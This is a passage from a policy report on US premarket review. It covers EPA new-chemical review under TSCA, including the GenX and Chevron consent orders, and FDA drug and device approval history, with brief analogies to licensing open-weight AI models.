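A better objection is that the EPA was not holding up all of these cases. The council describes its backlog as cases "pending at EPA", but of the 427 notices under review on 1 April 2025, 136 were waiting for the company, 55 to provide more information and 81 to sign an order. The 291 still with the EPA were more than it had completed in any year since 2020.

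Late information from companies adds to the delay. When a company sends new data during the review, for example to show that workers will have less contact with the chemical than the EPA assumed, staff may have to redo the risk assessment. In the six months to March 2025, the EPA completed 258 assessments, 80 of which were rework of this kind. Environmental groups see this as a way for companies to bargain for a more lenient finding after seeing the agency's concerns. Engler blames the delays on several causes, including poor submissions, thin resources, the EPA's own errors and its reading of key terms, and says a lack of data is not the main one. Both accounts can be true, since a first submission can be poor even if no missing test would have changed the result.

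The EPA attributes the backlog to its workload. It must now make a formal determination on every submission, up from about 20% before 2016, which it calls an approximately fivefold increase. But companies now file fewer notices. They filed roughly 650 a year in the last twelve years of the old law, a fifth of which is 130, and about 210 a year from fiscal year 2019 to 2024. By this rough measure, the number of determinations rose by about 60%, although each one may now take more work because an order or a published finding must follow.

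The EPA also has fewer people to do the work. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the agency's chemicals office under President Biden, testified that about a quarter of EPA staff had left in the year before March 2026, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026).

### What the delay costs

Industry's evidence on lost products consists mostly of examples. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican who chaired the March hearing, described a company that labels its newest products "non-TSCA" because it develops them for every market except the United States. He said the EPA's conditions forced another company to burn its wastewater when it wanted to recycle all of it. He also said that a new chip-making chemical can need up to 15 years of testing in the United States, while Europe and Asia grant approvals in under three months.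 The 15-year figure must be a projection or include years before the 2016 law, which was not yet ten years old.

The American Chemistry Council cites the fall in submissions as evidence that companies have given up on the American market. The EPA's figures show that notices fell from 413 in fiscal year 2018 to 202 in 2019. But fiscal year 2019 began in October 2018, when the EPA raised the fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000, and companies may have decided that some chemicals were worth the old fee but not the new one. The figures show that the new system discourages applications, but not how much of the fall is due to delay and how much to the fee, or whether the chemicals that were never submitted were any safer than those already on sale.

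New chemicals often replace old ones, which stay in use while the EPA reviews their substitutes. If the substitute is safer, delay can harm health as well as sales. Engler complained that the EPA restricts even some substances that meet the standard for its own list of safer ingredients. Nobody has counted how many of the pending chemicals would replace a more harmful one.

### The December 2024 rule

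For eight years after Congress changed the law, the EPA's regulations still contained a sentence allowing a company to start manufacturing a new chemical when the review period ran out. The agency was already following the new statute, but it removed the sentence only in its December 2024 rule, which took effect on 17 January 2025.

The most important change concerned exemptions, which make up more than half of the submissions the EPA receives each year. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review rather than a full one. Under the old rules, the company could start manufacturing after 30 days unless the EPA had objected. Most new chemicals therefore remained under a notify-and-object system until 2025, long after Congress had ended it for full notices. The 2024 rule requires the EPA's approval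 for these exemptions too. It also closes the low-volume exemption to PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals, and to certain other substances that persist and build up in living things.

The EPA did deny applications in the earlier exemption reviews. Between June 2016 and April 2025 it granted 79% and denied 14%, and in fiscal year 2022 it denied 119 of 304. A notify-and-object regime could thus turn down more than a third of applicants when the agency had the staff and the will to object within 30 days. If the review ran late, the company could start manufacturing anyway.

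The rest of the rule is meant to reduce rework. It specifies how much detail a notice must contain and what happens when a company amends one during the review, and it lets companies suspend the review period by e-mail for up to 30 days. The EPA expected to save about $1.1 million a year and companies to pay a net $203,150 more. The rule does not require companies to run new tests before filing.

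The rule has had no visible effect on the size of the queue. The EPA had 571 cases under review on 1 January 2025, just before the rule took effect, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond gives the same number for 1 June 2026. The queue might have grown without the rule, especially given the loss of staff. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, an environmental health group, leads the challenge to the rule in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court scheduled oral argument for 13 August 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond thought in June that a decision might not come before the end of the year.

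### Europe's minimum data set

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation since 2007, requires a fixed set of data and is often summed up as "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data that increase with the tonnage. At one tonne the list includes skin irritation, gene mutation in bacteria and short-term toxicity to water fleas. At 10 tonnes it adds a 28-day study of repeated doses, which covers the kind of harm that the EPA had predicted least accurately in the joint project with Europe. At 100 and 1,000 tonnes it adds longer studies and studies of reproduction. For the most expensive tests the company first submits a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency, and it can sell the substance in the meantime. The silence rule favours the company, which may start three weeks after it files unless the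 agency tells it that the registration is incomplete. At that stage the agency checks whether the required items are there, and it later examines the quality of only some files. The United States, by contrast, now has a strict silence rule and no minimum data set.

### Proposals to change section 5

The EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026, which gave Congress an opportunity to revise the rest of the law. Republicans in both chambers released drafts early that year.

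The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would still require the EPA to make a finding on each notice, but it would largely undo the 2016 rule on missing data. Section 5(e) now says that the EPA "shall" issue an order, and the draft would change this to "may". It would also change an "or" to an "and", so that insufficient information would no longer justify an order without a further finding about risk or exposure. This would restore the two-part test of the 1976 law. To rely on risk, the EPA would have to show that an unreasonable risk was "more likely than not" to occur, even though it had just found that it knew too little about the chemical. A company could once again benefit from a lack of tests on its chemical.

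The House draft would also have the EPA consider only the conditions of use identified in the company's notice when deciding whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk or is unlikely to. That would write into law a stricter version of the approach that environmental groups attacked in 2019 and 2020. If another member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, has already approved a chemical, a company could apply for an exemption under which the EPA would presume that the approved uses were safe unless it had evidence to the contrary.

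Other parts of the draft address delay directly. The EPA would have to assign staff within 10 days and meet the company within 30. If it missed a deadline, the head of the agency would have to explain why in writing and could not delegate the task. A company could suspend its own review for no more than 180 days. These changes would put more pressure on the EPA but would not give it information about untested chemicals any sooner.

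The Senate draft, which Senator Shelley Moore Capito released on 26 February, concentrates on new chemicals. It would sort notices into faster and slower tracks by novelty and complexity, let accredited outside reviewers do part of the work, and create an expedited route for limited uses. It would also extend the fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026).

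At the March hearing, senators and witnesses disagreed about whether this draft would restore the old silence rule. Senator Alex Padilla, a Democrat, feared that chemicals would be approved because an understaffed EPA had missed a deadline, and Freedhoff said this would resemble a return to the 1976 law. Bergeson & Campbell, whose chemist had testified for industry, replied that it saw only one way for a chemical to reach the market after a missed deadline, a "stewardship" pathway. Even on the firm's reading, then, the draft would restore the silence rule for some chemicals.

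House Democrats overwhelmingly opposed the House draft (Borst, *Hearing shows partisan divide over TSCA reforms*, 2026). Members of both parties on the Senate committee largely agreed that the Senate draft needed more work (E&E News, *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering*). Whitehouse offered to vote for a simple renewal of the fees if the parties could not agree on anything else. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates sent a letter urging the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

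Congress then postponed the amendments as elections approached, and on 2 September President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended the fees only to 11 December 2026, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. Democrats won both chambers in November. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, expected that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably leave the substance of the law alone. In early December 2026 the 2016 version of section 5 was still in force, and the EPA's power to charge for its reviews was due to expire in less than a week.

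## Two EPA consent orders: GenX and fuels made from plastic waste

Most of the new chemicals that the EPA restricts go on sale under a consent order, in which the company accepts conditions in return for permission to start. An order protects people only if its conditions are right, the company follows them, and the EPA notices when it doesn't. A 2009 order for the chemicals known as GenX and a 2022 order for fuels made from plastic waste are unusually well documented because reporters, lawyers or auditors examined them after something had gone wrong. Because the orders drew attention that way, they can't be used to estimate how often orders fail.

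### The terms of the GenX order

In 2008 DuPont sent the EPA notices for two chemicals, an acid and its ammonium salt. The salt is a processing aid for making fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes Teflon. DuPont called the technology GenX, and most people now use that name for the chemicals. DuPont meant them to replace PFOA, an older processing aid that lasts for years in the environment and had turned up in wildlife and human blood.

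DuPont submitted far more test data than most applicants, including 28-day studies in rats and mice, but nothing on cancer or other long-term effects. The scientists who ran the rat study put the highest harmless dose for males at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The EPA's reviewer put it at 0.3, because the reviewer counted changes in the blood and liver that the scientists had considered normal adaptation. The EPA's *Consent Order and Determinations Supporting Consent Order* explains that the data so far suggested GenX was less toxic than PFOA, but the agency wanted more tests because it expected the chemicals to persist in the environment and possibly become a major substitute for PFOA.

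The EPA and DuPont signed the order in January 2009.

| Subject | What DuPont agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Workers | Provide impervious gloves, protective clothing, goggles and respirators. Instead of respirators, DuPont could keep the chemicals below 0.01 milligrams per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours |
| Releases | Capture and destroy, or recycle, 99% of the chemicals in its waste water and air emissions |
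| Testing | Complete seven studies before total production passed set volumes |
| Customers | Sell only to customers that accept the same worker protections and achieve the same 99% |
| Records | Keep records of production, sales and release controls for five years and show them to EPA inspectors on request |

The order required DuPont to do more testing as production grew. Before production passed a first volume, DuPont had to study how rodents absorb and clear the chemical, and test its effects on young fish, water fleas, and reproduction in rodents and birds. Before production passed a second volume, it had to finish a 90-day toxicity study and a long-term study that included cancer. The final reports were due at least 14 weeks before DuPont passed each limit, to give the EPA time to read them. If the results pointed to an unreasonable risk, the EPA could demand new precautions, and DuPont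 would have two weeks to comply or stop, unless it contested the finding.

The public cannot tell how much GenX DuPont could make before the tests were due, because the EPA removed both volumes from the published order as confidential business information.

### Whom the order bound

A consent order binds the company that signs it but can pass to a successor, as the GenX order did. DuPont transferred its GenX business to a subsidiary, Chemours, which became a separate company on 1 July 2015 and took over the order's obligations along with the right to manufacture.

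The order applied to customers only through DuPont, which had to obtain their written agreement before shipping anything. If DuPont learned that a customer had broken the agreement, it had to stop supplying that customer unless it quickly obtained a written promise to comply. After a second breach, DuPont could resume deliveries only with the EPA's written permission. The order did not require customers to keep records.

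Once the EPA had added the chemicals to its inventory, rival manufacturers could make them without following the order's restrictions. DuPont promised not to encourage others to do so, but it could not stop them.

A significant new use rule (SNUR) closes this gap when the EPA lists departures from an order's terms as new uses. But a SNUR is weaker than an order, partly because it cannot require tests. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Comments on Updated Working Approach To Making New Chemical Determinations* (2020) point out that the EPA must issue a SNUR through public rulemaking, and that anyone affected can then challenge it in court. With an order, the agency knows which company has agreed to the terms and can reopen them when test results arrive. The two therefore work best together, with an order for the first company and a SNUR for other companies.

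An inspection report from July 2018 recorded that the EPA had still not issued a SNUR for either GenX chemical, more than nine years after the order. During that time, the 99% limit applied only to DuPont, its successor and their customers. The 2016 law now requires the EPA to consider a SNUR after each such order.

### GenX in the Cape Fear River

In June 2017, North Carolina newspapers and broadcasters reported that GenX was in the Cape Fear River, downstream of Chemours's Fayetteville Works factory. Hogue's *Investigation At US EPA Probes Oversight Of GenX Manufacture* reports that the factory's releases polluted the drinking-water supplies of hundreds of thousands of people.

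EPA inspectors first visited the factory to check its compliance with TSCA on 28 and 29 June, eight years and five months after the agency signed the order. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020) found that until then the agency had only tracked and reviewed what the company sent in. A headquarters office had negotiated the order without consulting the enforcement office that would have to check compliance with it. Nobody had sent a copy to the regional inspectors, who learned of the order when headquarters asked them to carry out the inspection.

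The order also did not apply to GenX that formed only as a by-product with no separate commercial purpose, a weakness that more inspections would not have fixed. The 99% limit covered GenX that DuPont made to use or sell, but a plant that produced the same molecule while making something else could release it into the river without breaking the order. Chemours told local officials in June 2017 that the GenX in the river was a by-product of another process at the plant.

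The EPA sent Chemours a notice of violation in February 2019, twenty months after the first inspection. It listed six violations at Fayetteville, none of which involved a breach of the GenX order. Three concerned SNURs for other chemicals. Chemours had used one of these chemicals, a raw material for other fluorinated compounds, without the enclosed process its SNUR required, and had failed to tell a customer that the rule existed. The SNURs gave the EPA grounds for enforcement at the plant that the GenX order did not, because of the order's exemption.

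The EPA did find a breach of the 99% limit at another Chemours plant, Washington Works in West Virginia, which uses GenX to make fluoropolymers. Inspectors went there in October 2017 to follow up on the Fayetteville visit. Chemours had been sending the state regulator monthly reports on the plant's waste water. The inspectors multiplied the GenX concentrations in those reports by the flow of water to estimate how much had left the plant, then compared that with how much the plant had used. They had no figures for releases to the air, so the real shortfall may have been larger.

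The same reports showed no breach of West Virginia's limits, so the plant was obeying its state permit while breaking the federal order. A percentage limit is hard to check because an inspector needs to know how much of the chemical went in and how much came out. EPA staff told the inspector general that orders more often ban releases or set a numerical limit. They defended the 99% limit as strict but achievable, and it probably was the stricter choice for a small user. But the EPA could have done the West Virginia calculation in any year for which the plant had the data, and nobody did it until the scandal in North Carolina.

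The late inspection also limited the evidence available. The order required the companies to keep most records for only five years, so by October 2017 they could lawfully have discarded those from its first three years. The records that Washington Works gave the inspectors went back only to July 2015, when Chemours separated from DuPont.

The notice did not impose a fine, but it gave Chemours 14 days to send any further information and 30 days to describe how it would comply. Such notices are relatively rare under TSCA, according to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *EPA Citation to Chemours Shows Enforcement Push Under TSCA*. North Carolina went further that month and obtained a court-enforceable agreement that required Chemours to test private wells, supply replacement drinking water to affected residents and cut its discharges to the river, according to North Carolina DEQ's *Chemours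 Consent Order*.

The inspector general recommended that the EPA's enforcement office approve the consent order terms it would have to check. The agency first offered only to consult that office, which the inspector general rejected. The EPA then adopted a procedure under which enforcement staff review and approve each order. O'Donnell (2020) accepted the plan that August in *Acceptance of Planned Corrective Actions for Office of Inspector General Report*.

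### Chevron's fuels from plastic waste

In June 2021 the oil company Chevron sent the EPA notices for 18 chemicals that it wanted to make from discarded plastic at its refinery in Pascagoula, Mississippi. Some were fuels or fuel ingredients. The 2016 law was now in force, so Chevron had to wait for a decision. The EPA found that it had too little information and that the chemicals might present an unreasonable risk, and on 25 August 2022 it signed one consent order for all 18.

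In the order, the EPA estimated that breathing emissions linked to one of the jet fuels would give cancer to one in four people exposed over a lifetime. The EPA normally accepts a risk of one in a million for a new chemical. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the only protection the order required was gloves for workers.

ProPublica and the *Guardian* published the figure in February 2023, almost six months after the EPA signed the order. The EPA declined to give them the full 203-page risk assessment, so ProPublica obtained it through a freedom-of-information request. The assessment gave a higher lifetime cancer risk, 1.3 in 1, for an ingredient of boat fuel. The EPA confirmed the calculation and said it had left this figure out of the order by mistake. It had also left out an estimate that seven in every hundred people would develop cancer if they ate fish from contaminated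 water throughout their lives.

A probability cannot be greater than one, but estimates of this kind can be, because they usually multiply a person's exposure by a measure of the chemical's potency, a shortcut that works only when the risk is small. A result of 1.3 means that the exposure in the model was extreme, the chemical was very potent, or both, not that everyone would get cancer.

The EPA attributed the one-in-four estimate to its exposure assumptions. For the jet fuel, it had assumed that every plane at an airport was idling on the runway and burning a full tank, and that people living nearby breathed the exhaust every day of their lives. It also said that the order had mislabelled the source of the pollution, and that "stack air" should have referred to exhaust from aircraft and boats, not from the refinery's chimneys. Michal Freedhoff, then head of the chemicals office, told a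 senator that the risk to the refinery's neighbours was about one in 100,000, which is far below one in four but still ten times the level the agency normally accepts.

These explanations make the alarming figures less credible, but they don't make the order any sounder. ProPublica spent weeks asking the EPA for a realistic estimate for people near the planes and boats, and the agency did not provide one. The EPA could have ordered tests or air monitoring before Chevron started production if it thought its model was wrong, and it needed much stronger restrictions than gloves if it thought the model was right.

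The EPA also argued that the new fuels carried much the same risks as fuels that refineries have made for years, and that existing laws would deal with those risks. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable if somebody has measured the existing risk. But most petroleum fuels are older than TSCA, so the EPA was comparing the new fuels with products it had mostly not assessed under that law.

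### The lawsuit and the withdrawal

In April 2023 Cherokee Concerned Citizens, a group from a neighbourhood about a mile from the refinery, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the order. Earthjustice's *Community Sues EPA for Allowing Production of Petrochemical Fuel* announced the case. The EPA replied that the group had sued too late, and the court put off ruling on that until it heard the rest of the case.

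The agency never filed a defence of the order itself. EPA's *Unopposed Motion for Voluntary Remand* (2024), filed on 20 September, asked the court to send the order back so that the agency could withdraw it. The agency had "substantial concerns" that it might have made the order in error. Shari Barash, the head of its new chemicals division, declared that cautious assumptions about both hazard and exposure had together exaggerated the risk, and that the EPA might reconsider its models and look at whether the fuels could contain contaminants. The agency first set out its reasons for thinking the risk exaggerated in 2023, months after it signed the order, so they were not part of the record for that decision.

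The motion left open whether Chevron would eventually get permission. Once the EPA withdrew its consent, the order would become void and the agency would have to review all 18 notices again. The group agreed that the order should go back to the EPA but wanted the court to cancel it outright. Anthropocene Alliance, a coalition that includes the group, later announced that a judge had invalidated the approval. Katherine O'Brien, the group's lawyer at Earthjustice, told ProPublica that a new approval could still put her clients at risk.

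In June 2023 the EPA had proposed SNURs for the 18 chemicals. Companies would have had to notify the agency before making them, so that it could check the plastic-based oil for contaminants such as dioxins, heavy metals and PFAS. The EPA withdrew the proposal in July 2025, citing the litigation, according to the industrial hygienists' association AIHA (2025).

### Weighing the two orders

The best argument for consent orders is that refusing a new chemical can prolong the use of a more harmful one. PFOA was already in use, and the EPA had evidence that it was more harmful than GenX. If the EPA had required DuPont to finish a two-year cancer study before making any GenX, fluoropolymer makers might have used PFOA for longer. The EPA set the workplace air limit for GenX at the level recommended for PFOA's ammonium salt, explicitly to "level the playing field" and let the substitute enter the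 market.

Orders can also produce evidence that nobody would otherwise pay for. DuPont submitted the required studies, the EPA acknowledged them in August 2011, and the inspector general's office heard of no problems with the testing. The testing terms worked because DuPont could not expand production until the EPA had its reports, whereas its business did not depend on whether an inspector ever visited Fayetteville.

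Getting the evidence late is a problem, however, when a substance does not break down. The EPA predicted in 2009 that GenX would persist, yet it let production begin before it had the long-term results. If those results had been alarming, the agency could have stopped the factories but not removed what they had already released.

The EPA could have fixed part of the GenX failure at little cost by sending the order to its regional office in 2009, making one early visit and comparing the discharge reports with the plant's use of the chemical. But most of the failure in North Carolina seems to have come from the by-product exemption, which a more careful draft would have narrowed. Better monitoring might have found the GenX in the river sooner, but the order gave the EPA little power over that pollution.

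Inspections would not have helped with Chevron's order, because the fault was in the EPA's decision. Journalists found it by reading the order and requesting the documents behind it, and a neighbourhood group forced the EPA to answer for it in court. The EPA took 25 months from signing the order to asking for its return. Chevron had not started making the chemicals, so nobody had breathed the exhaust and the agency could still undo its mistake. If the company had moved quickly, people might have been exposed before the EPA acted.

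### Conditions on published weights

The terms of the GenX order depended on a known company with known plants. Inspectors could visit the plants, ask for the company's records and, in principle, make it stop. The EPA mostly failed to use these powers, but when it used them in 2017, it found violations at both plants.

An agency that attached similar terms to an open-weight release would have these powers over the developer and almost nobody else. Suppose it let Larkspur publish its model on condition that users keep the trained refusals in place. Larkspur could make everyone who downloads the file accept that condition, as DuPont made its customers sign an agreement. But DuPont could enforce its agreement by refusing the next delivery. Someone who has downloaded a model needs no further deliveries and can copy it for people who never agreed to the condition. A rule for all users, modelled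 on a SNUR, would in theory cover those people too, but the agency would not know who they were.

The testing terms would not work for published weights either. DuPont could start with a small volume but had to do more tests as the volume grew, and the EPA could stop it from increasing the volume until the results came in. Weights cannot be published in a small volume, because a single download allows unlimited copying. An agency could use staged testing for a hosted model by requiring further tests before the number of users passes a set level, and allow publication of the weights only after the last results are in.

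Before publishing the file, Larkspur would therefore have to meet any condition meant to limit what strangers do with the model, including the fine-tuning test missing from its application. Afterwards, the agency could still require the company to report incidents or publish corrected versions, but it could not withdraw permission before anyone had used the product, as the EPA did with Chevron's order.

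## Drugs and medical devices at the FDA: from a sixty-day wait to approval

Congress replaced the notify-and-object rule for new drugs with an approval requirement in 1962, 54 years before it did the same for chemicals. Most medical devices that need a review followed in 1990. Human trials of new drugs are still under a notify-and-object rule, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both designs today.

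### Sixty days under the 1938 Act

Until 1938 a company could sell a drug in the United States without showing that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective antibacterial drug, in a sweetened liquid and sold it as an elixir. The solvent, a relative of antifreeze, killed 107 people, many of them children. The government could fine Massengill only for calling the product an elixir, which by definition contains alcohol, when it had none (Bren, *FDA Consumer*, 2001).

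The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. Under section 505, the application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing, and the company could start selling, unless the FDA postponed that date or refused the application (text reproduced by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018). The FDA could postpone the date in writing, to the 180th day at the latest, and had to offer the company a hearing before refusing the application.

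The 1938 Act was much stricter about missing data than the 1976 chemicals law. The company had to submit full reports of its safety tests, and the FDA had to refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or if it had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. Unlike the EPA, the FDA needed no further finding to do so.

### How Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on the market in dozens of countries. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors thought it would be an easy first application.

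Kelsey could delay the application without refusing it. If a reviewer told a company that its application was incomplete, the FDA treated it as withdrawn, and a new sixty-day period began when the company resubmitted it. Reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day because an application was approved automatically if they forgot about it. Kelsey understood that one application had been approved this way.

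The 1938 Act did not require Kelsey to prove thalidomide unsafe in order to deny it, although Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* presents her as having to. Her objections were mostly about what the file lacked. The human evidence consisted largely of doctors' testimonials. The pharmacologist on the review worried that animals survived enormous doses only because they absorbed so little of the drug. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read the original German reports and found mistakes in the company's translations. Kelsey sent her first letter on 10 November 1960, and the company resubmitted with more data, which she again found inadequate.

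Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after months on thalidomide. She asked Richardson-Merrell to check for the same effect in American patients. She also reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves in a few months might harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. The company would not study the question, though it offered to put a warning on the label. In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to severe malformations in newborns. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. By then thalidomide had harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

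The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) objects that the FDA never rejected thalidomide and might well have eventually approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter law of 1962 would not have kept the drug out. They may be right, since rats and mice are much less sensitive than humans to thalidomide's effects on the fetus, and the animal tests of the time could easily have missed those effects. Kelsey's delay gained fourteen months, during which doctors in other countries discovered the harm in their own patients. It would have achieved much less if no one anywhere had been taking the drug.

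The law also let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research almost without supervision, and Kelsey could not prevent this. Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients. The company told some of the doctors that they did not need to bother much with records. Kelsey had a list of only thirty or forty investigators, and the FDA learned the true number after the drug was withdrawn. Bren counts 17 American children with deformities caused by thalidomide. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, counts ten whose mothers got the drug from American sources and took it early in pregnancy.

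### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had tried for years to pass a bill meant partly to lower drug prices. After thalidomide, Congress passed a revised version without most of the price provisions, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases.

U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing on whether it was approvable, but a company could no longer start selling just because the FDA had not responded. The FDA also gained the power to suspend an approval immediately if it found an imminent hazard to public health.

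Besides proof of safety, Congress now required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. To address the gap that Richardson-Merrell had used, it also let the FDA require animal test results before any human trial, records of the trial, and signed agreements from doctors to supervise the patients and not pass the drug on. Doctors generally had to get their patients' consent.

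### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known case against the amendments. Companies had introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a molecule nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs varied with demand for medicines, and from that he predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments. He therefore attributed a fall of roughly 60% to the law.

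He then asked whether the lost drugs had been worth having. If exaggerated claims had led doctors to buy useless drugs before 1962, he reasoned, they would have bought fewer once they learned better. He compared demand for new drugs just after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that the amendments had saved consumers only about $100 million a year in wasted spending. He estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year from fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million a year from weaker competition.

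The second step depends on doctors learning from experience. At hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Seidman, a political scientist who reviewed the dispute, notes that doctors usually cannot learn much about a drug without large controlled experiments. If he is right, steady sales may mean only that doctors kept believing the original claims.

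The FDA disputed the first step of Peltzman's argument. It pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which Peltzman had allowed for in his model. It also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, so the law had mostly stopped trivial ones. Peltzman answered that "important" was a matter of opinion, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a statistically significant change.

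Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman said he was not a pharmacologist, but he mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, which some patients with asthma could take more safely than the American alternative. Doctors later linked practolol to severe eye damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

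William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, made the argument by comparing, drug by drug, what reached the market in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He found that the United States lagged well behind, a gap that became known as the drug lag. He judged that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. This evidence impressed the FDA more than Peltzman's had. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing.

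One official was part of the cause. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and that several of its staff blamed this official, who distrusted whatever drug companies told him. Kelsey had been just as sceptical, but under the 1938 Act she had to give the company a specific reason every sixty days or the drug would go on sale. After 1962, an official could keep a drug off the market simply by not answering.

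The amendments introduced approval, proof of effectiveness and controls on trials together, so Peltzman's 60% can't be attributed to the approval requirement alone. Proof of effectiveness and controls on trials account for much of the added expense. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958, 12,370 for one in 1962 and about 72,000 for another in 1968. Reviews under the old law also took longer than its wording suggests, averaging about seven months in the late 1950s, because the FDA could restart the clock for other drugs as it did for thalidomide.

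*Peltzman Revisited* finds that the FDA's faster handling of generic drugs after 2017 increased competition and lowered prices, and that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. Both cases support quicker decisions, which Congress or the agency can bring about without making approval automatic when a deadline passes. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) argues for accepting weaker proof when patients have little to lose. For pancreatic cancer, it cites a calculation that regulators should accept a 24% to 28% chance of approving a useless drug, compared with the usual 2.5%. The same reasoning would call for more caution where a mistake harms people who did not choose the risk.

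### Human trials may start after thirty days

A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its animal results, its manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. *New drugs* (2016), a part of the US Code, allows the trial to begin 30 days after the FDA receives this file unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The FDA can also order a hold during the trial. Its grounds include an unreasonable risk to the participants and, under FDA regulations, too little information to judge that risk. As under the 1938 Act, the company may proceed if the FDA does not act, but the FDA can stop it if the data are insufficient.

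This is tolerable for trials because the FDA can still stop a trial if it misses a danger in the first 30 days. Early trials usually involve a few dozen people, the company knows which doctors have the drug, and the supply ends when the company stops sending it.

A hold still comes too late for anyone the drug has already harmed. Kelsey's oral history describes a test of two morphine-like drugs at the University of South Dakota in the early 1950s, in which two volunteers lost consciousness and died. The researchers stopped partway through the third person's injection, and that person recovered. Stopping limited the deaths to two, and a hold can do little more than prevent further harm in this way.

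An exemption for trials works only if the trials are genuine. Richardson-Merrell's 2.5 million thalidomide tablets were officially experimental too. A developer that lets selected testers use a hosted model can cut off their access, as a drug company can stop supplying a trial. Sending the weights to a thousand outside testers would be closer to what Richardson-Merrell did, since any tester could pass the file on.

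### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

Congress created the modern rules for medical devices in 1976. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most in Class I, such as bandages, need no review before sale, most in Class II need a premarket notification, and most in Class III need premarket approval, as NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) summarises. To get premarket approval for a heart valve, for example, the maker has to provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the valve is safe and effective.

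Premarket notification is nicknamed 510(k), after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale, rather than prove that it is safe in absolute terms. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. Laboratory tests are often enough. A device with no suitable predicate goes into Class III by default, unless the FDA agrees that its risks are low enough for a lower class.

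Although 510(k) is called premarket notification, it is now an approval regime. Under the 1976 law, a company had to give the FDA 90 days' notice but did not have to wait for an answer. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 changed the definition of equivalence so that a device qualifies only once the FDA issues an order finding it equivalent, and a company that hears nothing must keep waiting. NTIA suggests that premarket notification on the FDA's model could suit limited-risk AI systems, but under that model Larkspur would have no right to publish on day 91 if it had heard nothing.

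| Route | What the company must show | If the FDA has not decided in time | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, 1938–1962 | Safety | Sale may begin | Ground for refusal |
| New drug, since 1962 | Safety and effectiveness | Company must wait | Ground for refusal |
| Human trial of a new drug | Acceptable risk to participants | Trial may begin after 30 days | Ground for a hold |
| Device, 510(k), 1976–1990 | Equivalence to a device on sale | Sale may begin after 90 days | FDA may find it not equivalent |
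| Device, 510(k), since 1990 | Equivalence to a device on sale | Company must wait | FDA may find it not equivalent |
| Device, premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Company must wait | Ground for refusal |

### How well equivalence has worked

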